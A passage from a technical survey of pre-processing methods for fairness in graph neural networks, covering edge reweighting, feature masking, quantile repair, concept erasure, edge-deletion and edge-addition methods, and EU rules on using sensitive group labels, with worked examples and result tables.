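To estimate the bias-free graph, Wang and colleagues calculate a second ratio, R̃, in the same way but without the sensitive attribute. They then give each existing edge a weight of R̃/R.

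Suppose a network has 50 men, 50 women and 100 edges, of which 40 join two men, 40 join two women and 20 join a man and a woman. Gender is the only attribute, so R̃ is 1. About half of all possible pairs are same-gender, but 80% of the edges are, so R is 1.6 for same-gender edges and 0.4 for mixed edges. The weights are therefore 0.625 and 2.5. The 80 same-gender edges now count as 50, and so do the 20 mixed edges, which lowers homophily to 50%.

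Wang and colleagues apply these weights while training a model to predict edges, and class the method as in-processing. But the weights depend only on the data, so a data holder could calculate them and attach them to the graph before anyone chose a model. If the assumptions hold, training on the weighted edges is equivalent on average to training on the bias-free graph.

One of those assumptions is that gender affects who connects to whom, but not the number of edges for each combination of the other attributes. But exclusion may have prevented some edges from forming. The weights cannot restore these edges, so a woman with no edges would still have none. The method also treats all same-gender edges alike, whether they came from preference, exposure or exclusion.

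A more serious objection concerns people's attributes, which Wang and colleagues assume are already in place when the edges form. In a real network, friends can influence each other's choice of job, and gender can affect a person's job before any edge exists.

Suppose another network has 50 engineers, 45 of them men, and 50 nurses, 45 of them women. People link only to others in their own occupation, and within each occupation they ignore gender. About 82% of the edges join people of the same gender. But gender has no effect on who links to whom once the method accounts for occupation, so every edge gets a weight of 1 and the correction changes nothing. If employers had kept women out of engineering, the bias-free graph would preserve the effects of that exclusion.

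The conclusion also depends on whether analysts treat the attributes as independent of each other. With many attributes, few pairs share any exact combination, and the estimates become unreliable. Wang and colleagues suggest that analysts can then assume independence, which in practice means ignoring the non-sensitive attributes. In the example, this shortcut would give same-gender edges a weight of 0.61 and mixed edges a weight of 2.78, cutting homophily from 82% to 50%. The same network therefore needs either no correction or a large one, depending on whether occupation counts as a legitimate reason for an edge. Wang and colleagues did not use the shortcut in their main experiments.

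### Correction needs group labels

Calculating R requires the sensitive attribute of the people at both ends of every edge, just as b_attr requires it for every person. Where it is missing, an analyst can try to infer it, but even modest errors can leave much of the bias in place. Suppose the analyst guesses gender in the 100-edge network above and is wrong about a random 10% of people. Homophily would appear to be about 69%, so the weights would be too mild. After the correction, homophily would be 50% by the analyst's labels, but real homophily would still be about 71%.

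The law can restrict the use of group labels too. In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits most uses of data that reveal, among other things, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for correcting bias. This exception was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and inserted a broader Article 4a. It lets providers of high-risk systems use the special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and where other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must limit re-use, secure the data, control access, keep the data from other parties,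 document why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

Article 4a gives the same permission, under the same conditions, to organizations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For them, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and the article does not oblige them to look for such bias. A separate proposal to change data protection law was not yet in force in October 2026, when Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the member states had agreed on their position. For pre-processing, the duty to delete the labels makes later models harder to check for fairness. A statistics office that publishes a graph without providing or deploying any AI system may also fall outside Article 4a, and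 would then need another legal basis for using ethnic labels to correct the graph.

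## Correcting node features

Once a data holder has the group labels and has decided which differences to correct, the feature matrix is the simplest place to start. Corrections range from deleting one column to transforming every column at once.

### Deleting the sensitive column

Deleting the column that records the sensitive attribute is easy, but it is enough only when the remaining features carry little information about the group. Often they contain proxies, and deletion achieves little. Kamiran and Calders found no benefit on US census data. On a synthetic network, Song and Palanisamy found that deleting both sensitive attributes lowered the squared distance correlation between the features and those attributes only from 72.76% to 72.68%. On a network whose other features they had debiased, the same step lowered it from 29.50% to 4.46%.

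Real features rarely meet that condition. *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (Yang, Fu and Li, 2025) found that housing, guarantors and length of residence all have different distributions for men and women in the German data. None of these reveals a client's gender on its own, but combining weak proxies makes gender easier to predict. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and several independent features are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups and means half a standard deviation apart. One such feature is enough to guess gender with 60% accuracy, ten with 79%, and 25 with 89%.

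The edges can also reveal a node's group. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out that repeated message passing can strengthen this signal even when the sensitive column is left out.

### Masking proxy columns

A stronger correction also removes the columns that correlate most with the sensitive attribute. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*. They calculated each column's Pearson correlation with the sensitive attribute, which measures linear association on a scale from −1 to 1. They then masked the four most strongly correlated columns, including the sensitive column itself, by setting all their values to zero.

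Their main finding was that message passing can change which columns are the strongest proxies. On German, the seventh column had little relation to gender before propagation but correlated strongly with it afterward. On Credit, the correlations hardly changed. In the earlier six-person graph, one round of averaging raises the correlation between value and group from zero to 0.58.

Wang and colleagues therefore compared two ways of choosing the four columns, by correlation in the original features and by correlation after propagation. The table gives ΔSP in percentage points for a plain neural network that ignores the edges, a GCN, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which is a GNN that adds up neighbours' values.

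| Dataset | Model | No masking | Ranked on original features | Ranked after propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | plain network | 29.3 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| German | GCN | 35.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| German | GIN | 13.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Credit | plain network | 11.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Credit | GCN | 12.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Credit | GIN | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.0 |

On German, masking cut ΔSP by more than two thirds in every model, and ranking the columns after propagation reduced it slightly further. The GCN's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 74.1% to 73.8% with the original ranking and to 72.8% with the post-propagation ranking. On Credit, masking four columns barely reduced ΔSP.

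Wang and colleagues attribute the extra gain on German to the change in correlations during propagation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain network also gained, and it never passes anything along the edges. Results on German also vary a lot. When Qian and colleagues tested unmasked models in 2024, the GCN's ΔSP was 36.7 ± 11.6 points, a spread nearly four times the difference between the two rankings. Their plain network's ΔSP was only 7.3. Correlations can clearly change during propagation, but these experiments are weak evidence of how much fairness a data holder gains by accounting for this change. German's edges also connect clients with similar features, so the change may differ in size in a network of real friendships.

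Later methods often learn what to mask. FairVGNN, which Wang and colleagues based on their finding, learns a masking probability for each column while training a GNN against an adversary. Yang and colleagues replace the mask with weights between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates separately for each person. Both methods depend on a particular GNN during training, so neither counts as pre-processing.

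### Quantile repair

Masking throws away everything in a column, including real differences between members of the same group. Quantile repair keeps the column but gives both groups the same distribution. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed it for ordinary tables. It first finds each person's rank within their own group, and then replaces the person's value with the median of the groups' values at that rank:

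new value = F_A⁻¹( F_s(x) )

F_s(x) is the rank of value x within group s, as a fraction from 0 to 1, and F_A⁻¹(u) is the median of the groups' values at rank u. With two groups, the median is the midpoint between their values.

| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | Repaired value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| middle | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| highest | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

The Wasserstein distance between the groups falls from 4 to 0, so nobody can infer the group from this column alone. The labels and the order within each group stay the same, but the order across groups changes. The highest member of A had a lower value than anyone in B, and now has a higher value than two of B's three members. The spacing also changes, from 1 to 1.5 in A and from 2 to 1.5 in B. In an invented example from Feldman and colleagues, a woman with an SAT score of 750 and a man with 500 both end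 up with 625. Whether that corrects an error depends on how accurate the original scores were.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the median distribution has the smallest possible total Wasserstein distance from the groups' original distributions. With two groups, however, the midpoint is not the only distribution that achieves this minimum. Raising everyone in A to B's values would take the same total movement, so using the midpoint is a choice about whose records to change.

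Quantile repair needs the group label of every person whose record it changes, including people who join the network later. Feldman and colleagues note that the groups used for ranking need not be the sensitive groups. They cite a Texas rule that ranks students within their high school, which correlates with race, and admits the top 10% of each class to the state's main university.

The method also needs values that can be ranked. Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their data, and *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), which builds on their method, repairs only numerical features. Yes-or-no columns can be ranked, but they have only two values, so many people tie. Suppose 70% of men and 50% of women own a home. At ranks between 30% and 50%, the men have a 1 and the women a 0, so the repaired value is 0.5. Two in seven of the home-owning men and two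 in five of the women without homes must receive this value, and the column gives no basis for choosing them.

Feldman and colleagues repair each column separately, and they prove only for a single column that the repaired data hides group membership. For example, a dataset might record whether each person owns a home and whether they have a guarantor. If every man has both or neither and every woman has exactly one, each feature can be equally common in the two groups. Quantile repair then changes nothing, but the two features together identify everyone's gender. The method also ignores edges, so it would change nothing in the six-person graph.

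### Shrinking a column

A milder alternative to masking is to multiply a column by a weight θ between 0 and 1. EDITS, for example, learns one such weight for each feature. Shrinking a column reduces its measured bias in exact proportion. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the sorted values in two groups of n people, then

W(θX⁰, θX¹) = (1/n) Σ | θaᵢ − θbᵢ | = θ · (1/n) Σ | aᵢ − bᵢ | = θ W(X⁰, X¹)

Propagation in the EDITS measure is linear, so multiplying a column by θ multiplies its propagated values by θ, and the column's structural bias falls by the same factor.

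However, multiplying the column by θ removes no information unless θ = 0, which is the same as masking it. For any θ above zero, a model that gave the original column a weight of w can give the shrunken one a weight of w/θ and make identical predictions, because (w/θ) × θx = wx. With θ = 0.01, the Wasserstein distance between the groups in the table above falls from 4 to 0.04, but a cut-off of 0.035 still separates them perfectly, as 3.5 did before.

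Distance correlation computed on a single column would show no improvement when that column shrinks, because it does not depend on the column's scale. When computed on several columns at once, it can fall if one of them shrinks, because that column then contributes less to the distances between people.

Shrinking can still change what a model learns, because developers often add a penalty on large weights. Take a linear regression on one column with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whose covariance with the label is c. If the penalty is proportional to λw², the column's influence on the prediction is

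θw = c / (1 + λ/θ²)

With λ = 0.1, the influence is 0.91c at full size and 0.09c after shrinking the column to a tenth. Shrinking the column this much has the same effect as making its penalty 100 times larger. With no penalty, the influence is c whatever the value of θ. Stopping training early can act like a penalty, because the model needs time to build up a large weight.

A data holder can't rely on shrinking a column by a factor θ, because many developers rescale features before training. Feldman and colleagues, for instance, rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. Dividing by the column's range or standard deviation cancels θ exactly. Scale doesn't affect decision trees anyway, since they only compare values with cut-offs. Shrinking does remove some information if the data holder rounds the column to two decimal places before publishing it, because small values become zero.

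Partial quantile repair, proposed by Feldman and colleagues, has a similar weakness. It moves each value only a chosen fraction of the way to its repaired value, to preserve more accuracy. Moving values halfway turns 1, 2 and 3 into 1.75, 3 and 4.25, and turns 4, 6 and 8 into 3.25, 5 and 6.75, which halves the Wasserstein distance. But if everyone in A starts near 0 and everyone in B near 10, even a 90% repair leaves them near 4.5 and 5.5, as easy to separate as before.

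*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* compares this with random repair, which fully repairs the values of a randomly chosen share of people and leaves the rest unchanged. If 90% of people have their values repaired and the groups are the same size, nobody could guess a person's group from this column with more than 55% accuracy on average. However, two people in the same group with identical records can end up with different values.

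### Features that come from text

The features of many networks come from text, such as users' biographies or posts. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Information about gender is spread across many of these numbers, so there is no obvious column to delete. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested 42 combinations of language-model features and GNNs on graphs with text. Representations built with language models contained stronger signals about edges, labels and which nodes had been in the training data. These findings concern privacy in general rather than gender or race, but they suggest that richer features give an attacker more information to exploit.

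One option is to correct the text before embedding it. *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025) proposes using a language model to remove sensitive information from each node's text, or to write a new description without it. According to *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, methods that consider graph structure, prompts and language-model bias together have received little study. There is more evidence on concept erasure, which edits the embeddings, but the experiments below used texts and images with no edges between them.

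### Linear concept erasure

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method, short for least-squares concept erasure, that gives every group the same mean embedding. For two groups, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ] / [ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ]

where x is one person's embedding, μ is the mean over everyone, δ is the difference between the two group means, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The fraction is a score for how far x leans towards one group, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. This removes one direction out of, say, 768. Among all linear transformations that equalize the group means, it changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance. Unlike quantile repair, it applies the same formula to everyone, so new people need no group label.

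*LEACE* proves that the group means are equal if and only if no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower expected loss than one that gives everybody the same answer. This holds for every convex loss function, including the usual ones. When the means are equal, any linear model's average score is also the same in both groups, although the shares of people above a cut-off can still differ.

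The guarantee does not cover non-linear models. LEACE would change nothing in the earlier example of men with savings of 0, 4 and 8 and women with 4 each, but a non-linear model can learn that values far from 4 belong to men. He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared linear and non-linear classifiers in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. After LEACE, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute in new photographs with an average AUC of 54% to 55%, where 50% is chance. Small neural networks reached 86% to 90%. The linear result was slightly above chance because the guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the formula.

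Erasing gender may not make predictions fair, even for linear models. *LEACE* tested the method on biographies embedded with BERT, a 2018 language model, and used to predict each person's profession. The equal opportunity gap between men and women, combined across professions, fell from 19.8 points to 8.4, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 15.8 points. The retrained figure matters more for pre-processing because later users will train their own models on the corrected data.

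He and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. Suppose 80% of men and 50% of women repay their loans, and a linear score averages 10 for people who repay and 0 for those who don't, regardless of gender. Men then average 8 and women 5. LEACE makes these averages equal, for example by raising women's scores by 3 points relative to men's. But women who repay then average 3 points more than men who repay, so the correction creates a gender difference among people with the same outcome. Whenever the sensitive attribute and the label are associated, a linear method that equalizes the groups overall must either leave such differences or destroy the linear signal about the label.

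He and colleagues propose equalizing the group means separately within each outcome instead. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube. LEACE reduced a linear model's AUC from 90.7% to 73.1%, while their variant reduced it only to 86.5%. Within each diagnosis, the tube was about equally detectable after either method. But their variant requires the task labels, so it doesn't suit a data holder who must correct the graph before anyone has chosen a task.

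### Non-linear erasure and message passing

Newer methods try to match the groups' whole distributions instead of only their means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn which directions of the embedding to drop so that the groups become hard to tell apart in what remains. The user decides how many directions to keep, and dropping more removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information in the embedding.

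*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, which passes the embeddings through a series of small networks that each reduce a measure of dependence similar to distance correlation. On BERT embeddings, non-linear classifiers could still guess gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance after the best earlier methods, but only about as well as chance after Obliviator. Obliviator preserved more accuracy on the main task when it had the task labels, and when the embeddings came from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a newer model than BERT. It lost more accuracy when the training sample exaggerated the link between race and the label.

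These results cover the classifiers that Akbari and colleagues tried. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every non-linear model without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated.

On a graph, LEACE's guarantee can fail after one round of averaging. In the six-person graph, both groups start with a mean of 4, but after one round the means are 4.67 and 3.33, so even a linear classifier can use the difference. With plain averaging, a data holder could prevent this by also removing the direction in which the group means differ after each round. This works because erasure combines columns while averaging combines rows, so the order of the two operations doesn't matter. Covering three rounds would remove at most four directions out of several hundred. But a typical GNN also applies a non-linear function in every round, and the guarantee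 would not extend to that.

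## Correcting edges

Correcting the features does not change the edges, along which a GNN mixes neighbours' values. A data holder can delete edges, add them, or weight them so that some neighbours count more than others. Most methods do this to lower sensitive homophily, on the reasoning that people with neighbours from both groups are harder to tell apart by group. Homophily is easy to measure and change, but lowering it does not always lower structural bias.

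### Editing the six-person graph

In the six-person graph, each group has the values 0, 4 and 8, and each has a hub linked to its other two members. The hub's value is 8 in group A and 0 in group B. The table shows how changes to the edges affect the distance between the groups after one round of plain averaging.

| Change to the edges | Sensitive homophily | Wasserstein-1 distance after one round |
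|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1.33 |
| delete the edge between the 0 and the 8 in each group | 100% | 2.67 |
| delete the hub's edge to the 4 in each group | 100% | 0 |
| halve the weight of every edge | 100% | 0.67 |
| add an edge between the two hubs | 80% | 0.67 |
| swap each person's neighbours for people with the same values in the other group | 0% | 1.33 |
| delete every edge | no edges left | 0 |

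Deleting the edge between the 0 and the 8 doubles the distance between the groups. Group A ends the round with 0, 6 and 6, and group B with 2, 2 and 8, so the gaps between their sorted values are 2, 4 and 2. But both groups now average 4. Before the deletion they averaged 4.67 and 3.33, so anyone who checked only the means would think the correction had worked. Further rounds don't help, because the two people still linked in each group already have the same value.

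Deleting the hub's other edge has the opposite effect. In each group, the remaining pair averages its values of 0 and 8, so all six people end at 4. This makes the groups identical, but a model could learn nothing from the result because everyone has the same value.

The new edge between the hubs lowers A's hub from 4 to 3 and raises B's from 4 to 5. The distance falls to 0.67 after one round and 0.33 after two, and approaches zero with further averaging because everyone is now connected. Deleting every edge also gives a distance of zero, because both groups started with the same features, but it leaves no network.

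Lowering homophily is therefore a different goal from lowering structural bias. The first four rows all have 100% homophily, but their distances range from 0 to 2.67. The swap reduces homophily to zero and changes nothing else, because everyone's neighbours have the same values as before.

The two targets come closer together in large networks whose features differ between the groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have average savings of 4 and 8, and a share h of each person's edges stays within the group. The neighbours' average savings then differ between the groups by (2h − 1) × 4, which is 3.6 when h is 95% and zero when h is 50%. This assumes that the neighbours are typical members of their groups, which is not true in the six-person graph.

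### FairDrop: random deletion with a bias

Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, delete edges at random but choose same-group edges more often. They adapted a survey technique called randomized response, in which a coin toss decides whether people answer a sensitive question truthfully. FairDrop marks each edge with a 1 if it joins different groups and a 0 if it joins members of the same group. It then flips each mark with probability ½ − δ and keeps the edges whose mark is now 1. The result is:

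P(keep a mixed edge) = ½ + δ

P(keep a same-group edge) = ½ − δ

The user sets the parameter δ between 0 and ½. At 0, FairDrop deletes half of all edges regardless of group. At ½, it deletes every same-group edge and keeps every edge between groups. Spinelli and colleagues used 0.25 in their main tests, which keeps 75% of edges between groups and 25% of same-group edges.

In a network with 80 same-group edges and 20 mixed ones, FairDrop at δ = 0.25 keeps about 20 of the same-group edges and 15 of the mixed ones, so homophily falls from 80% to 57%. On Pokec-z, where about 95% of edges stay within a region, the same setting would delete nearly three quarters of the edges and still leave homophily at 86%. Reaching 50% there would require δ = 0.45 and delete more than 90% of the edges. On the six-person graph, the distance after one round averages exactly 1.33 over all the copies that FairDrop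 could draw at δ = 0.25, so on average the distance does not improve.

Spinelli and colleagues call FairDrop a preprocessing technique, but it is only partly separate from training because it draws a new copy of the graph for every epoch, or pass through the training data. In their main tests, which ran for 200 epochs, each same-group edge appeared in about 50 of the copies. A data holder could publish a single copy before anyone has chosen a model, because FairDrop needs only the edges and the group labels. But that copy would leave out about three quarters of the same-group edges, and the tests don't show how well a model trained on it would perform.

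The main experiment was on link prediction, in which a model predicts whether two nodes share an edge. Fairness measures for this task have to compare pairs of nodes. The usual parity gap is the difference between the rates at which the model predicts links for same-group pairs and for mixed pairs.

Like ΔSP, this gap can be nonzero even for a model that makes no errors. Suppose a test contains 100 linked pairs, of which 80 are same-group, and 100 unlinked pairs, of which 50 are same-group. A model that makes no errors predicts links for 80 of the 130 same-group pairs (62%) and 20 of the 70 mixed pairs (29%), a gap of 33 percentage points.

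Spinelli and colleagues used three citation networks, in which the nodes are scientific papers and the sensitive attribute is a paper's topic. They trained a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows the parity gap in percentage points.

| Network | Model | All edges | Half the edges, unbiased | FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
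| Cora | GCN | 53.5 | 56.4 | 52.9 |
| Cora | GAT | 54.9 | 53.7 | 48.9 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 42.6 | 44.9 | 42.6 |
| Citeseer | GAT | 42.4 | 42.6 | 42.9 |
| PubMed | GCN | 43.9 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| PubMed | GAT | 42.3 | 43.5 | 37.4 |

On this measure, FairDrop clearly helped only the GAT on Cora and PubMed and had no effect on Citeseer, although the paper concludes that it improved fairness on every dataset. Utility held up well. The GCN's AUC on Cora rose from 88.0% to 90.1%, but unbiased deletion produced the same rise, so FairDrop's bias towards mixed edges can't explain it. Citation networks are also an odd test of fairness, since papers have good reason to cite others on the same topic.

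A second experiment used 4,039 Facebook users, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Spinelli and colleagues applied FairDrop while training node2vec, a method that represents each node based on the nodes that appear near it in random walks through the graph. Classifiers predicted a user's gender from these representations with only 50% to 51% accuracy, compared with 52% to 59% for two other fairness methods. However, a neural network given the representations of both people on an edge predicted their genders with 99% accuracy. This may partly reflect memorization, because each user has dozens of edges and the same people could appear in both the training and the test data.

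Köse and Shen (2021), in *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning*, set the deletion rates from the network itself instead of from a fixed δ. They keep each mixed edge with probability p and each same-group edge with probability

p × (number of mixed edges) / (number of same-group edges)

With 80 same-group edges, 20 mixed edges, and p = 1, the method keeps all the mixed edges and a quarter of the others, which gives a homophily of 50%. A variant treats edges within each group separately, so that a large group's internal edges don't dominate. The stated aim is to make an edge equally likely between any two people, whatever their groups, but equal counts achieve this only when the groups are about the same size. If one group is much larger, mixed edges are heavily over-represented. Like FairDrop, this method makes altered copies of the graph during training.

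### Scoring edges without training a model

Random deletion treats all same-group edges alike. Kose and colleagues instead rank them with a score that needs no trained model:

score of an edge between i and j = 1 / min(dᵢ, dⱼ) if i and j are in the same group, and 0 otherwise

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of connections the two people have. The method deletes the highest-scoring edges up to a chosen limit. It starts with edges of people who have few connections, because losing one same-group edge changes their mix of neighbours most. If a woman has one male and one female friend, deleting her edge to the female friend leaves her with only male friends. If she has 50 friends of each gender, deleting one such edge hardly changes the mix.

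In the main experiment, Kose and colleagues deleted 10% of the edges in networks that included German and Credit. They report that a substantial share of the edges must be deleted before fairness changes noticeably. They used a linear model with three rounds of propagation, and the baseline deleted the same number of edges at random. Using their score to choose which edges to delete reduced the fairness gaps by up to 40% without noticeable loss of accuracy.

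They class the method as post-processing because they designed it to repair a model that has already been trained. After deleting the edges, they adjust the model's weights to approximate retraining on the edited graph. The adjusted model closely matched a retrained one, at a ninth to a twentieth of the running time. This match is useful to a data holder because later users would retrain on the edited graph. The score depends only on the edges and the group labels, so a data holder could use it before any model exists.

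The score works against people with few connections. An edge to someone with only one connection gets the maximum score of 1, so the method starts by cutting people off from their only neighbour. A GNN can then use only those people's own features, although the network already contained the least information about them.

The score also ignores feature values. In the six-person graph, every edge leads to someone with a single connection, so all four score 1. The method could not distinguish the edges whose deletion would bring the distance to 0 from those whose deletion would raise it to 2.67.

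### Changing the weights of existing edges

Reweighting alters the graph less than deletion because it keeps every relationship in the data. The weights for the bias-free graph are calculated before training, from edge counts alone. *On Dyadic Fairness* shows theoretically that regulating the weights of existing edges contributes to fairer link prediction.

The method from that paper, FairAdj, learns the edge weights while training a link predictor. It alternates between adjusting the weights to make the predictions fairer and training the predictor on the adjusted graph. The final weights therefore suit one model and one task, which makes FairAdj an in-processing method.

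In Spinelli and colleagues' comparison, FairAdj reduced the parity gap far more than FairDrop did. On Cora, FairAdj's stronger setting cut the gap from the plain GCN's 53.5 points to 32.3, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 71.8%. On Citeseer, the gap fell from 42.6 points to 31.0, and AUC fell from 86.7% to 82.5%. FairAdj was also slower, taking 16 to 41 seconds on Cora, compared with 2 for FairDrop.

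Reweighting existing edges cannot help people whose neighbours all belong to their own group. If a woman in the network is connected only to other women, changing the weights only changes how much each of those women counts.

### Matching the groups' connection patterns

*All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Laclau, Redko and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that tries to give two groups the same distribution of connections, much as quantile repair does for a single feature. It represents each person by their row of the adjacency matrix, which lists everyone they are linked to.

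1. Split the rows by group, for example into women and men.
2. Calculate the squared distance between every woman's row and every man's row. If all edges have a weight of 1, this is the number of people to whom exactly one of the two is linked.
3. Find the cheapest way to match the women with the men, where the cost is the total distance between matched rows. This is the optimal transport problem that also defines the Wasserstein distance. If the groups differ in size, the matching splits people into fractions.
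4. Replace each person's row with a blend of their own row and the rows of their matches in the other group.

For a woman, the last step is

new row = π₀ × (her own row) + π₁ × (average row of her matches)

where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of women and men in the network. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and the method matches Anna, whose friends are Beth and Carol, with David, whose friends are Carol and Eric. Both end up with a full-strength edge to Carol and half-strength edges to Beth and Eric. The method has weakened one true friendship for each of them and invented another.

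An optional penalty of strength λ keeps people with similar connections similar after the repair. A higher λ preserves more of the original network and more of its bias. The method does not train a model and outputs a corrected adjacency matrix, so it fully counts as pre-processing.

Laclau and colleagues tested the method on a network of links between 1,490 US political blogs and a network of 3,790 computer scientists who have written papers together. The sensitive attribute was political leaning for the blogs and the continent where they work for the scientists. They measured fairness by disparate impact, the rate of predicted links among mixed pairs divided by the rate among same-group pairs, so 1 means parity. They also measured how well a classifier could identify the sensitive attribute from the nodes' representations. The "random edges" baseline added edges between random members of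 different groups. All the figures below are for representations learned with node2vec.

| Network | Graph used | Link prediction AUC | Disparate impact | AUC for guessing the sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blogs | original | 75% | 0.10 | 97% |
| blogs | repaired | 66% | 0.54 | 78% |
| blogs | repaired, λ = 1 | 73% | 0.25 | 94% |
| blogs | random edges | 53% | 0.43 | 63% |
| co-authors | original | 98% | 0.14 | 77% |
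| co-authors | repaired | 78% | 1.26 | 58% |
| co-authors | repaired, λ = 1 | 81% | 1.02 | 58% |
| co-authors | random edges | 54% | 0.43 | 59% |

The repair did better than random edges, which left the link predictor performing close to chance. But it greatly reduced utility on the co-author graph, where the version without the penalty also overcorrected, making links between groups more likely than links within them. The results also depend on how nodes are represented. With conditional network embedding, the repair raised disparate impact on the blog graph from 0.03 to 0.83, while AUC fell only from 93% to 86%.

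The same Facebook network that Spinelli and colleagues used had little to correct. Its assortativity by gender was only 0.09, where 0 means that edges are unrelated to gender, and the repair left disparate impact at 0.80. On the blogs, assortativity fell from 0.81 to 0.14.

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Laclau and colleagues prove that, for groups of equal size, disparate impact between pairs is at most the same ratio calculated for individuals. Because a higher ratio is fairer, this is an upper bound on fairness, and a guarantee would need a lower bound. For example, if a model predicts five links for every man and five for every woman, all within their own gender, the ratio is a perfect 1 for individuals but 0 for pairs.

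The most segregated networks also provide little information for choosing a matching. When two people have no neighbours in common, the squared distance between their rows is the sum of their numbers of connections. If no edges cross between the groups, this holds for every match, so every complete matching has the same total squared distance. The six-person graph is such a case. Pairing the hubs with each other and blending the rows reduces the distance after one round to 0.44, but another pairing with the same total squared distance leaves it at 1.2.

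Size is another obstacle. The largest network in these tests had 4,039 people, whereas Pokec-z would require more than a billion distances if its two groups were about equal in size. In *Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport*, Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) present DyadicOT, another pre-processing method based on the same principle, and report that it was fairer than other methods on two benchmark graphs.

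### FairEdit: adding edges during training

Loveland, Pan and colleagues (2022) argue in *FairEdit* that discrimination leaves a network with missing edges, which deleting other edges cannot restore. Their main example is redlining in the mortgage markets of Chicago and Milwaukee. Redlining, the practice of restricting loans and insurance in certain neighbourhoods, separated racial groups into distinct communities, so records from those cities may contain few connections between the groups.

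FairEdit adds edges between groups and deletes edges within groups while it trains a GNN. After each training step, it proposes a random set of edits and measures the difference between the GNN's predictions on the current graph and the edited one. It estimates how strongly each edit affects this difference, makes the edit with the largest effect permanent, and continues training on the new graph.

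This procedure finds the edit that changes predictions most, which may not be the one that makes them fairest. Loveland and colleagues also tested a slower version that tries every possible edit and keeps the one that most improves a fairness score. The score is the share of people whose prediction changes when the method flips their recorded sensitive attribute.

FairEdit meets the test for pre-processing only loosely, because a GNN's behaviour determines the edits. Someone could pass on the edited graph it produces along the way, but that graph would reflect the model that shaped it. Loveland and colleagues present FairEdit as a training method.

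The main experiment compared FairEdit with ordinary training on German, Recidivism and Credit. These are the results for a GCN, with F1 as a percentage and the gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Training | F1 | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | ordinary | 64.6 | 40.6 | 37.9 |
| German | FairEdit | 69.2 | 44.8 | 46.3 |
| Recidivism | ordinary | 77.3 | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| Recidivism | FairEdit | 81.3 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
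| Credit | ordinary | 79.3 | 13.7 | 13.6 |
| Credit | FairEdit | 79.7 | 12.2 | 12.5 |

FairEdit made the GCN fairer on Recidivism, slightly fairer on Credit and less fair on German. GraphSAGE, another GNN, became less fair on Recidivism, where its ΔSP rose from 0.2 to 1.5 points. Loveland and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so some of these differences could be noise. The slower version of FairEdit made about ten edits, fewer than one for every 2,000 edges in German, where ΔSP rose from 40.6 to 42.8 points.

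The FairEdit paper suggests that its results were mixed because both sensitive groups are evenly spread across the labels, which would make the datasets "inherently very fair". A better explanation may be that analysts drew the edges in all three datasets by formula, linking only people with similar records. Redlining could have distorted those records, but it couldn't have prevented an edge drawn this way. These datasets therefore can't test whether adding edges makes up for past exclusion.

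### Swapping neighbours

*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents Fair-ICD, a method that both deletes and adds edges. It keeps edges between people from different groups. Where a person has a neighbour from the same group, it looks for someone in the other group whose features are most like the neighbour's, and links the person to them instead. For example, if the groups are men and women and Anna's friend Beth is a 30-year-old nurse, Anna's new neighbour might be a male nurse of about 30.

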